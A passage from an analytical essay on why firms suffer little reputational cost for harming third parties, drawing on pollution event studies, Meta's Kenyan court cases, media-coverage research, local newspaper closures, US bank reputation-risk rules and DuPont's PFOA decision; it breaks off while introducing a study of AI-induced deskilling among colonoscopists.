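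The finding that firms lose no reputation for wronging third parties is uncertain because it rests on 14 cases. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% range from a reputational loss of about 1.8% of a company's value to a gain of about 2.7%. The average company in the sample was worth about £24 billion, so the data can't rule out an average loss of several hundred million pounds.

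The type of offense is a bigger limitation. Seven of the 14 were failures to report trades to the regulator, and four were breaches of rules against money laundering. These rules exist to protect the public, but a late trade report does not physically injure anyone. Investors might care little about such offenses and still react strongly to a firm that poisoned a river.

### Penalties for pollution

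Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies that broke environmental laws, a case much closer to Karpoff's electroplating firm. They found that these companies lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties. They concluded that the law disciplines polluters and reputation mostly doesn't.

According to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of the paper by the investment firm Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation and 1.58% when it first reported formal charges. Where the researchers knew the penalty, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleanup or legal compliance was $93.6 million.

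In the cases with penalty data, these legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the share price fell only 0.62%. The legal costs were larger than the fall, so they leave no reputational loss. In cases that the press first reported at settlement, investors may have already known most of the story. When those cases are excluded, lost reputation accounts for about 20.5% of the fall in value, though this share is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Karpoff's studies of fraud, lost reputation accounted for two-thirds of the fall or more.

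The size of the fall in share price depended on the eventual fine or damage award, but not on the type of harm, who brought the case or the clean-up bill. It is odd that the clean-up bill had no effect, since it was on average seven times the fine. Investors may have expected the company to pay for the clean-up eventually, whether or not anyone accused it. This is a reason to be careful with the exact split between legal costs and reputation, but it does not support the idea that public anger caused shareholders' losses. If anger had driven prices down, one would expect the type of harm to matter.

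Mirova advises analysts to "weight enforcement rather than outrage." That is sensible advice for an investor, and a manager can conclude from the same evidence that harming strangers costs a firm roughly what regulators and courts make it pay. The factor r in the formula for a firm's cost, its loss per dollar of harm once people blame it, is then little more than the legal penalty divided by the harm. A company that does $100 million of damage to a fishery and pays $13.2 million has an r of about 0.13, and public disapproval adds nothing that researchers can reliably detect.

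### Whether the penalty has grown

The pollution data end in 2000, before social media and before large funds began to advertise their environmental principles. Both could have made harming strangers more expensive. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result, then repeated the analysis with more recent cases. In the newer cases, share prices fell by less, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average.

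They also found that legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value. This does not necessarily mean that fines deter less. What a company saves by polluting, scaled up for the chance of escaping punishment, determines how large a fine must be to deter it, more than the company's total value does. Still, shareholders can more easily overlook penalties that shrink relative to a company's value, and reputational losses did not make up the difference.

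A more recent study might seem to point the other way. *Corporate pollution and reputational exposure* (Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri, 2024) compared the reported toxic chemical releases of 745 US companies from 2007 to 2019 with ratings of their reputational exposure from RepRisk, a data provider. Companies that released more had worse ratings, even after allowing for their other characteristics. The link was stronger where more residents were convinced that the climate is changing, and for companies about which investors had less information.

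Chortareas and colleagues describe this as harm to reputation, which it is in the everyday sense, but the rating is based on media coverage and public attention to a company's negative incidents. It doesn't measure whether customers left, staff asked for more money or lenders raised their rates. The study therefore provides evidence about n and a in the formula, the chances that people notice a harm and blame the firm for it, but little evidence about r. Its results are compatible with those of Brady and colleagues, since people can think worse of a polluter and keep buying from it.

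Whether disapproval now hurts a firm more probably depends on who disapproves. When an investor sells a polluter's shares on principle, a buyer who doesn't share the objection usually pays nearly the same price. Customers can switch easily only if a rival sells a similar product. Skilled employees may have the most power, particularly in an industry like AI, where a few hundred researchers would be hard to replace and can find another job within days. An AI company that harmed people it never deals with could lose these researchers if the harm disgusted them. A company with more replaceable staff wouldn't face the same pressure, even if its employees objected just as strongly.

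Brady and colleagues' method should have picked up any of these costs that investors foresaw, so the costs were probably small on average in the years they studied. Their data end before 2019, so a stronger effect in the 2020s would not contradict their findings.

### What share prices leave out

All these studies cover companies with publicly traded shares. A private company has no daily share price to study, and it may depend on a few backers whose opinions matter more than those of a thousand small shareholders. The results may therefore fit Anthropic, whose shares now trade, better than OpenAI, which is still private. Larger companies also tended to lose a smaller percentage of their value in the study by Armour and colleagues, although that result disappears in some versions of their analysis.

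The studies also include only wrongs that somebody discovered. They measure what a company loses once caught, which is more than it should expect to lose when it decides whether to dump its waste, unless it is sure of getting caught.

Data on reputational losses could hide some deterrence. Companies may avoid harming strangers in ways they expect to provoke a severe backlash, so researchers would disproportionately observe wrongs for which companies rightly expected little backlash. But companies should also avoid cheating customers when they expect a backlash, and the observed losses for cheating customers are still large. To explain the whole gap in losses, fear of backlash would have to prevent the costliest harms to strangers much more effectively than the costliest frauds on customers, which seems unlikely.

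The fraud estimates may also be somewhat high. Armour and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith, which examined a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, perhaps because it included milder cases. The difference in reputational loss between harming customers and harming strangers might be smaller for everyday misconduct than for scandals.

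There is fairly good evidence that a firm's reputation suffers less when it harms strangers than when it harms people it does business with. This evidence comes from two countries and two very different kinds of offense, and it agrees with a theory that predates most of the data. The evidence that harming strangers does no damage to a firm's reputation is much weaker.

### People who can neither leave nor complain

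In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Customers can do both, and their complaints carry weight partly because they might leave. The fishermen downstream of the electroplating firm aren't its customers, so they can only complain. Their complaint costs the firm money only if it persuades someone with power over the firm to act, such as a judge, a regulator or a customer who objects to the harm.

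Some people can't effectively punish a company that harms them. A child can stop using an app, but may not realize that it is doing any harm, and generally needs an adult to bring a lawsuit. Most children have parents who will complain for them, but future generations have nobody comparable. Campaigners can speak on their behalf, but they have to guess what those people will want, and a company won't lose sales now because people in 2100 will be unhappy with it.

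People in other countries can complain, but often to institutions with little power over the company. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes one such complaint, by the family of Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor. During the Tigray war, a viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and alleged that he had links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Three weeks after the first post inciting people against him, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. In December 2022, his son sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya, together with another Ethiopian who had been falsely accused on Facebook and a Kenyan civil-society group. They allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts.

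Leaving Facebook would not have protected the professor, since closing an account doesn't delete what other people write. Ethiopian users also had little chance of punishing the company by leaving, because they would have had to give up one of their few sources of information about a war in their country. Meta's Oversight Board noted in 2021 that Ethiopian media barely covered the areas in conflict and that people used Facebook to get and share news about them.

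That left the courts. Meta argued that it wasn't registered in Kenya and that its terms of service sent such disputes to the United States. The High Court refused to throw the case out because a contractor's center in Nairobi was reviewing Facebook's content for the region when the petitioners filed. According to Meta, the contractor stopped that work three months later. The family's access to this court thus depended on where Meta had outsourced content review. On November 12, 2026, almost four years after the filing, the court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence.

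### The moderators in Nairobi

The content moderators in Nairobi also say they were harmed. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company that provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, according to Hellerstein (2023) in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. Sama also did work for OpenAI, and ChatGPT content moderators were among those who demanded that technology companies acknowledge the harm to workers. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that a group of former Facebook moderators say the job left them with lasting psychological harm. Their legal dispute is partly about whether Meta is responsible for people it never formally employed.

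In theory, employees are among the counterparties whose distrust should cost a company money. If a job is known to damage people's minds, workers should demand higher pay or go elsewhere. That pressure is weaker here because the moderators' contracts were with Sama, so any rise in wages would reach Meta only through the price of Sama's services. People who badly need a job also can't hold out for better terms, however well they understand the danger.

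Complaining is risky for workers, and those who have to hide their names can't easily rally the public. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni reports that one of the moderators, identified only by a code name, accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating workers and dismissing anyone who didn't obey. Hellerstein also changed a moderator's name to protect him.

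These workers nevertheless drew more attention than people harmed at the far end of a supply chain usually do. They went to court, and reporters covered their case in Kenya and abroad. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability.

Sama suffered the heaviest visible losses. In April 2026 it announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract it had tried to keep, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November it told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). Sama blamed lawsuits, though losing the contract must also have hurt it.

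Meta's advertisers never had reason to fear for themselves. Under the terms-of-trade theory, we would expect them to keep buying advertisements and the losses to fall only on the company named in the workers' employment contracts. That company is now in liquidation and may be unable to pay what it owes. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that works on Africa's technology sector, wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies involved and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It objects that the present system leaves workers chasing a contractor while another company benefits from their work.

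## Which harms the press and the public notice

A harm that nobody hears about doesn't damage a company's reputation. In the formula for a firm's cost, the factor n is the chance that anyone notices the harm. The size of a harm is only one of several things that determine whether reporters cover it, and often not the main one, so a company's largest harms are not necessarily the hardest to hide.

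News coverage of causes of death can be far out of proportion to the number of people they kill. For Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), Hannah Ritchie and two colleagues counted how often the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website mentioned 15 causes that accounted for 76% of US deaths in 2023. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the United States that year, the ratio was over 18,000. The three outlets covered much the same causes despite their different politics.

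Some of this gap is reasonable. A murder is a crime that somebody has to solve, while a fatal heart attack at 85 may be nobody's fault, and readers don't need daily reports of such deaths. But a company can also cause illnesses that rarely make the news, for example by selling unhealthy food or polluting the air.

People tend to worry about what the news covers. In a 2024 survey cited by Our World in Data, 33% of US adults who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. Coverage may not explain the whole difference, because some people may follow crime news because they were already worried.

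### Newness and victims with names

Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow as today. A plane crash or a murder gives reporters something new to report. A factory that makes ten people ill every month for 20 years may therefore get less coverage than one that makes 100 people ill in an afternoon, although it harms 24 times as many people.

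Victims of rare events also have what Our World in Data calls "a face, a name, and a story that can be told." People tend to do more for one person they can picture than for a larger number they know only as a statistic, which psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect. The comparison of deaths and coverage can't separate this effect from newness, because a murder usually has both a new story and a named victim. Newness and identifiable victims both help explain why sexualized images of real people, such as those users made with Grok, are easy to report on.

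Some harms have no identifiable victims even in principle. Suppose a pollutant raises the number of lung cancer cases in a city from 1,000 to 1,050 a year. A reporter who wanted to interview one of the 50 extra patients couldn't find out which of the 1,050 they were.

### How many deaths it takes to make the evening news

Researchers comparing the coverage of different kinds of harm need many events with known death tolls, which natural disasters provide. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied 5,212 disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. They searched an archive of evening news broadcasts by ABC, CBS, NBC and, from 1995, CNN, and counted a disaster as covered if a broadcast mentioned it from two days before its recorded date to 40 days after.

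The networks covered about one disaster in ten. The last column of the table shows how many people each kind of disaster must kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one person, if the country, the date and the number of people affected are the same.

| Disaster | Share that the networks covered | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 30% | 1 |
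| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The last figure is so large because deaths have a weak effect on coverage. In the statistical model, ten times as many deaths raise the chance of coverage by about 14 percentage points. With the same number of deaths, a food shortage is 64 points less likely to be covered than a volcanic eruption. Closing that gap takes about 4.6 tenfold increases in deaths, or roughly 40,000 times as many.

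The exact number is unreliable because the sample contained only 38 food shortages, and the networks covered about one of them. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that a food shortage could need anywhere from several hundred to several hundred thousand times as many deaths as an earthquake to get the same coverage. But the order of the list is informative. Sudden, visible disasters are at the top, and most slow ones are at the bottom.

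Editors know where and when to send a camera crew after an earthquake, but a famine builds over months, and no single day of it stands out as news. Eisensee and Strömberg quote Andrew Natsios, an administrator of the US aid agency USAID, who wrote that slow disasters offer "fewer spectacular events to report on."

The networks also responded much more to deaths than to other suffering. A tenfold increase in the number of people injured, homeless or in need of immediate help raised the chance of coverage by only about three percentage points, but US relief decisions responded about as strongly to the number affected as to the number killed. A company that makes thousands of people ill without killing anyone may therefore get less attention than the suffering justifies.

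Distance also affects coverage. A disaster in Africa had to kill 45 times as many people as one of the same type and size in Europe to have the same chance of being covered by the networks. This makes things harder for people like the Ethiopian professor's family, who already had trouble finding a court that would hear them.

Natural disasters, unlike corporate harms, have no culprit, and a culprit makes a better story. The data are also old, and a half-hour broadcast has less room than a website. Fetzer and Garg (2025) partly address both problems in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*. They used 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries to measure how much more often outlets mentioned a foreign country in the three days after a disaster there. The 3,769 disasters they studied include technological accidents,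 such as transport crashes.

Mentions rose by 7.4% after earthquakes, 2.9% after technological accidents, 2.1% after wildfires and 1.3% after storms. There was no robust rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. The result for droughts is partly due to the method, because a drought has no meaningful first three days. Technological accidents had the second-largest rise, so a company that causes a sudden accident can expect reporters to take an interest.

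Fetzer and Garg's newer study suggests a smaller effect of distance. They estimate that a storm killing 100 people in Bangladesh increases German coverage about as much as one killing 43 in Italy, a ratio of just over two. This isn't directly comparable with the American ratio of 45, because it measures an increase in articles, while the American ratio measures the chance of getting any television coverage.

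### Competition from other news

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a student at a high school near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates, a month after the massacre at Columbine High School. The US networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid.

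Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether such cases are typical. They measured how crowded the news was by how many minutes broadcasts gave their top three items. The figure reached 16.5 minutes on October 3, 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder and NBC covered nothing else. They also used the dates of the Olympic Games, which are unrelated to how badly a foreign disaster hurts people.

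An extra 2.4 minutes of coverage for the top three news items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster, reduced the disaster's chance of coverage by four percentage points and its chance of relief by three. The Olympics reduced the chance of coverage by about five points and the chance of relief by about six. These effects are sizable, given that the networks cover only a tenth of disasters and the government sends relief to a fifth. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

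Rival news changes coverage without changing the disaster, so this design also shows that coverage influences officials. For borderline cases, which get on television only when little else is happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, since the government would help after a huge earthquake anyway and ignore many small floods even if they made the news.

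If corporate accidents compete for attention in the same way, the backlash against a company depends partly on luck. Two equally harmful chemical leaks could have very different consequences for the companies responsible if one happened on a slow news day and the other during an election. A risk manager can't know in advance how busy the news will be, so the best available estimate of the backlash is an average over busy and quiet days. That average can be proportionate to the harm even though the backlash against any particular leak is too large or too small.

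### What happens when a local newspaper closes

Coverage also depends on what a newspaper can afford to investigate. Turning a press release into an article costs almost nothing, while investigating a local plant may take months and produce no story. Local papers have few reporters, and they get about 60% of their revenue from advertising, some of it from the companies they would have to investigate. Their readers may also work for those companies. It is therefore unclear in theory whether a local paper restrains local firms at all.

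Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, tested this with 33 closures of US daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 49 counties. They used records of 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 facilities, such as factories, stores and mines, belonging to 1,383 listed companies. They compared violations in the three years before each closure with those in the three years after, and then compared that change with the change at facilities in the same state whose local paper had not closed.

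After a local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The effect was concentrated in counties that had only one local paper, and among companies that local papers had covered heavily. This makes a declining local economy a less likely explanation, because it should have affected prominent and obscure companies alike. Heese and colleagues found similar results for closures they could attribute to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising income from newspapers.

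The two percentages are easy to misread because they come from the logarithms of one plus the number of violations and one plus the penalties in dollars, and most facilities have neither in a given year. On these scales, a facility that goes from no violations to one with a typical $15,000 penalty moves up by 0.69 on the first and 9.6 on the second. If 1.6 more facilities in every 100 did so each year, the averages would rise by about 0.011 and 0.15, very close to the reported 1.1% and 15.2%. Both results may therefore reflect only an increase in the number of facilities with a violation. They don't show that the typical violation became more serious, although the paper suggests it did. The increase would still matter, because facilities averaged about 16 violations per 100 facilities each year, and 1.6 more would be a rise of a tenth.

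The true effect could be larger, because the data include only violations that federal agencies detected and punished. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety, so many of the people at risk were employees rather than strangers. But Heese and colleagues also found that facilities released more toxic chemicals after a local newspaper closed, which can harm anyone living nearby.

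Local pressure on plant managers may reconcile these findings with the studies in which polluters' share prices fell by no more than their legal penalties would explain. A critical front page can embarrass a manager in front of neighbors and bring a visit from a local official, even if shareholders in another state never hear of it. Talking Biz News quotes Heese as saying that without such coverage, "you can pay the penalty to regulators without it affecting your reputation."

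This is good evidence that press coverage restrains companies where it exists. It also suggests that the restraint is weakening in the United States, where local newspaper circulation fell by nearly half in two decades.

### Small losses to many people

Suppose a company's billing software overcharges 100 million customers by $10 each, for a total of $1 billion. A customer who notices the charge might need an hour to dispute it, and for most people an hour is worth more than $10, so complaining isn't worthwhile even if they are certain to get the money back. If the company instead took $10 million from each of 100 people, the total would be the same, but all 100 would hire lawyers and some would call a reporter.

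A company can escape backlash for harm that is spread thinly across many people, even when those people are its own customers, who are best able to punish it.

Somebody who sees the total loss has more reason to act. A lawyer who could combine the claims and keep 20% of the $1 billion would have $200 million at stake. A journalist could write a strong story about a company that took $1 billion, but not about one that took $10. But someone has to add up the losses first, and often only the company has the data.

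Losses that nobody measures in dollars are even harder to add up. One example, which Chakravorti found missing from Anthropic's prospectus, is the decline in skill among doctors who rely on AI.

### Backlash against lawful businesses

People can also get angry at a company that has done little or no harm. US bank supervisors recently decided this problem was serious enough to stop examining banks for reputational risk.

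The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in March 2025 that it would stop examining banks for reputation risk, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. The concern was that examiners could use such a vague category to push banks into dropping customers who were unpopular but broke no law. The title of the Federal Reserve's proposed rule, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026), refers to "politicized or unlawful discrimination."

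On April 7, 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, issued a final rule that forbids them to criticize or penalize a bank on the basis of reputational risk (OCC and FDIC, *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). It took effect on June 9 (Goodwin, *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk*, 2026). That month the three agencies also reissued 15 guidance documents without the term (OCC, 2026). The Federal Reserve no longer examines banks for reputational risk, but its own rule was still a proposal in June (Federal Reserve, *Regulatory Developments*).

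The agencies also gave practical reasons. In their experience, reputational risk had not helped to predict bank failures and had made examinations more subjective, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) summarizes. They argued that more measurable categories, such as credit risk and liquidity risk (the danger of running out of cash), already cover the real threats. According to the law firm Winthrop, they also saw no clear evidence that supervisors had prevented losses by protecting banks' reputations. These arguments about bank safety don't settle whether backlash is a useful sign of harm to the public.

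The new rule restricts regulators, but banks had their own policies. In a preliminary review, OCC (2025) quoted a bank that feared links to some gun makers and sellers would damage its business, particularly if people associated their guns with civilian violence. The bank would deal with them only if they followed what it considered "best practices" for selling guns. Most of the banks in the review restricted services to private prisons, and their concerns included the appearance of "profiting from incarceration and immigrant detention." According to Newsroom America, the OCC reported in October 2026 that the nine largest national banks all had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that disadvantaged people for their views or lawful businesses.

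Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) reports that experts consider the October findings politically motivated and reputational risk "very real." The financial crisis supports them on the second point, because banks rescued their off-balance-sheet vehicles, a danger that an examiner who looked only at contracts would have missed. The agencies can correctly reply that an examiner could ask about such rescues under liquidity risk, but the examiner would have to think to ask.

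Whether the banks' policies were false alarms depends on what one thinks of guns and prisons. Someone who believes that careless gun sales lead to killings will think the threat of backlash rightly made the banks cautious, while someone who believes the gun shops harm nobody will think the banks treated them unjustly. A bank's estimate of the backlash can't settle that disagreement, because it measures how many people object and how loudly, not whether they are right.

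The bank also has little reason to find out who is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns $20,000 a year from a gun shop and expects criticism over the account to cost it $50,000. It will close the account and come out $30,000 ahead. If the shop was run responsibly and loses $500,000 because it can't find another bank, the bank has caused that loss to avoid blame for harm the shop wasn't causing.

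## Harms that appear late or cannot be traced to one firm

A firm may not have to pay for a harm until decades after causing it, and by then nobody may be able to prove which firm was responsible. For example, the chemical company DuPont decided in 1984 to keep releasing a toxic compound around a plant in West Virginia. The case is unusually well documented because lawsuits later made thousands of the company's internal documents public.

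### What delay does to a cost

A dollar due in 30 years is worth less than six cents today to a company that wants a 10% yearly return. A young company whose investors want 25% a year would value that dollar at just over a tenth of a cent.

That calculation holds even for an owner who keeps the company forever, and managers usually leave much sooner. A manager with a 15% chance of leaving each year has about a 4% chance of still being there after 20 years. If she discounts at 10% and cares only about costs that arrive while she is in the job, a dollar due in 20 years counts for about 0.6 cents.

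Shares change hands faster still, but that matters only if the danger is secret. A buyer who expects a large lawsuit in 2050 will pay less for the shares now, so today's owner loses money by selling. If nobody outside the company knows of the danger, the owner can sell at full price, and the loss falls on whoever holds the shares when it becomes public.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont began using the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon in 1951. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used DuPont's internal documents to work out what the company knew and what each of its options was worth.

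By the end of the 1970s, DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment, and built up in human blood. In 1981 it monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled PFOA while pregnant, and two of the babies had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved its female workers out of the unit. In 1984 it found PFOA in the tap water of nearby communities.

That May, the heads of nine business units met to decide whether DuPont should stop using PFOA, keep using it but build an incinerator to cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the company's medical and legal departments wanted to stop. DuPont carried on as before and more than doubled production.

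The table gives Shapira and Zingales' estimates, all in 1984 dollars.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from making Teflon with PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Harm to neighbors' health without the incinerator | $369 million |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| DuPont's eventual legal payments, discounted | about $100 million |

The incinerator was clearly the best option for society, since it would have kept the profits and prevented most of the harm, at a cost that was a small fraction of either. The estimate of harm covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaves out all environmental damage. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the incinerator would still have been worth building.

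For shareholders, the comparison was between $18.8 million and the payments DuPont could expect to make. Those payments eventually came to about $1.1 billion, but Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8% a year because interest rates in 1984 were high. At that rate, the $670 million that DuPont agreed to pay in 2017 to settle some 3,500 lawsuits was worth only about $31 million in 1984. Most of the $100 million comes from smaller settlements around 2005. At a 4% rate, all the payments would have been worth about $390 million, although the present value of the incinerator's running costs would have been higher too.

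A company that considers only its shareholders will build the incinerator if

chance of getting caught × $100 million > $18.8 million

which means a chance above about 19%. Below that, polluting was the more profitable choice, even for a manager who correctly foresaw every payment.

Nobody knows what odds of a penalty the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales think they were below 19%. Their best evidence is from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let chemical companies report risks late without facing the full penalties. The agency received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. By that count, companies had been reporting at most a fifth of the risks they knew about, and a report doesn't always lead to a penalty.

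They also point to four pieces of luck behind DuPont's defeat. A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's staff had written candid emails without realizing a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just started to let people exposed to a toxic substance claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which produced a health study of about 65,000 people.

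If each of these events had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%. This argument is weaker than the EPA figures, because it covers only one way DuPont could have been exposed. Another lawyer or another leak might have exposed it instead.

The 19% threshold is also uncertain. The $18.8 million is roughly what the incinerator would cost if it ran forever. If it had run only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, it would have cost about $15 million, and the threshold would have been 15%. But DuPont had already been releasing PFOA for 33 years, and an incinerator couldn't undo those releases. If it had prevented only half the eventual liability, the threshold would have been 38%. Shapira and Zingales also leave out any loss of reputation. Including that loss would lower the threshold, though the studies of polluters' share prices suggest the loss would have been small.

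The documents don't show that the executives made this calculation. The memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure," although the memo left out key findings. Some executives may have believed this. The argument that polluting was profitable doesn't depend on what they believed, because a fully informed manager who cared only about shareholders could have made the same decision.

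### Why three safeguards failed at once

Lawsuits, regulation and reputation are all supposed to stop a company from harming the public, and people usually assume that when one fails, another will work. At DuPont all three failed, largely because outsiders did not know what the company knew.

Lawsuits over DuPont's PFOA pollution came too late to deter it. The pollution became public knowledge only in the early 2000s, and DuPont didn't pay the largest settlement until 2017. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had paid everything ten years sooner, polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of getting caught was below 7.4%, or below 3% if it had paid 20 years sooner.

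Regulators had little power over older chemicals. A 1976 law that DuPont had helped to shape let companies keep using chemicals already on the market, including PFOA. The EPA could demand tests only if it already had evidence of a substantial risk, and it depended on companies to supply that evidence against their own products. Regulators also had reasons to stay on good terms with DuPont. The West Virginia official who signed the first agreement with the company later joined the consulting firm that DuPont had hired to carry it out.

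In DuPont's case, several of the steps by which reputation turns public harm into a cost to the firm failed. DuPont's neighbors couldn't taste PFOA in their water. The local press depended on DuPont's advertising, and the national press took an interest only after lawsuits had produced documents it could quote. DuPont's customers had little reason to leave because the plant hadn't harmed them.

The people who ran DuPont in 1984 also faced little risk to their own reputations. Shapira and Zingales searched news archives and found no coverage that blamed the business executives involved in the decision. Of the 29 board members in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when serious press attention began, and the coverage did not connect the other ten with PFOA. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, went on to chair Bank of America and Shell, which both cited his commitment to sustainability.

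A company can outlast its managers, so in principle its reputation should suffer even if news of harm arrives late. But shortly before DuPont lost the first trial over residents' illnesses, it spun off the business that had used PFOA into a new company, Chemours. It has since referred reporters' questions to Chemours. Shapira and Zingales don't claim that distancing DuPont from PFOA was the main reason for the spin-off.

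Researchers who studied DuPont conclude that reputation deters harms that are "immediate, concentrated, and certain," but not those that are delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. One case can't show how often companies cause such harm, but they chose DuPont because it was rich, respected and known for thinking long term, and so seemed unlikely to cause it.

### Illnesses with and without a signature

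Mesothelioma is a cancer that people rarely get unless they have breathed in asbestos. It may appear decades after exposure, but the diagnosis itself points to the cause. Lawsuits over asbestos have driven large companies into bankruptcy.

PFOA has no signature disease. In 2012 a panel of scientists linked it to six conditions, including high cholesterol, thyroid disease and kidney cancer, which many people get without any unusual exposure to PFOA. Shapira and Zingales estimate that each year of exposure caused about one extra case of testicular cancer among the 70,000 exposed residents, too few for any local doctor to notice.

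Epidemiologists can still estimate the share of patients who would have stayed healthy without the exposure:

share caused by the exposure = (k − 1) ÷ k

where k is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. If a pollutant raises a city's lung cancer cases from 1,000 to 1,050 a year, k is 1.05 and the share is just under 5%.

In an American civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the illness. If the only evidence is statistical, k must be above 2. The company that caused 50 lung cancers would therefore owe nothing, because each of the 1,050 patients has only a 5% chance of being one of its victims. If the pollutant had instead raised the number of cancers to 2,100, each patient's chance would be 52%, and the company could owe damages to all 2,100 patients although it caused only 1,100 of the cancers. In practice, courts also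 hear other evidence about each patient, and most lawsuits settle. But a company that slightly raises a common risk for many people can do a lot of harm while k stays well below 2.

DuPont dumped so much of the chemical PFOA in a landfill beside the farmers' land that their cattle died. Shapira and Zingales write that if DuPont had dumped less or lined the landfill, the world might still not know about PFOA.

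### Harm with several contributors

Even when doctors can trace a disease to a particular substance, they may not be able to tell which company supplied it. Mesothelioma shows that a patient breathed in asbestos, but a shipyard worker may have handled asbestos from a dozen suppliers.

Blaming the whole industry gives each company too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose ten companies each cause $100 million of harm, and a court that can't tell their shares apart makes each pay a tenth of the $1 billion total. Each company then pays for as much harm as it caused. If one of them cleans up completely, the total falls to $900 million and all ten companies pay $90 million each. The company that cleaned up has prevented $100 million of harm but saved itself only $10 million, so it would not pay more than $10 million for the clean-up.

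The problem is worse when any one company's contribution would have been enough to cause the harm. If three companies each discharge enough poison into a river to kill every fish in it, each can truthfully say that the fish would have died even without its discharge.

### Doctors who work with AI

A loss of skill among doctors who use AI would be a harm of this kind. It would build up slowly and show only in statistics, and it could have several causes.

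The best-known evidence comes from Poland. During colonoscopies, doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four clinics began using an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

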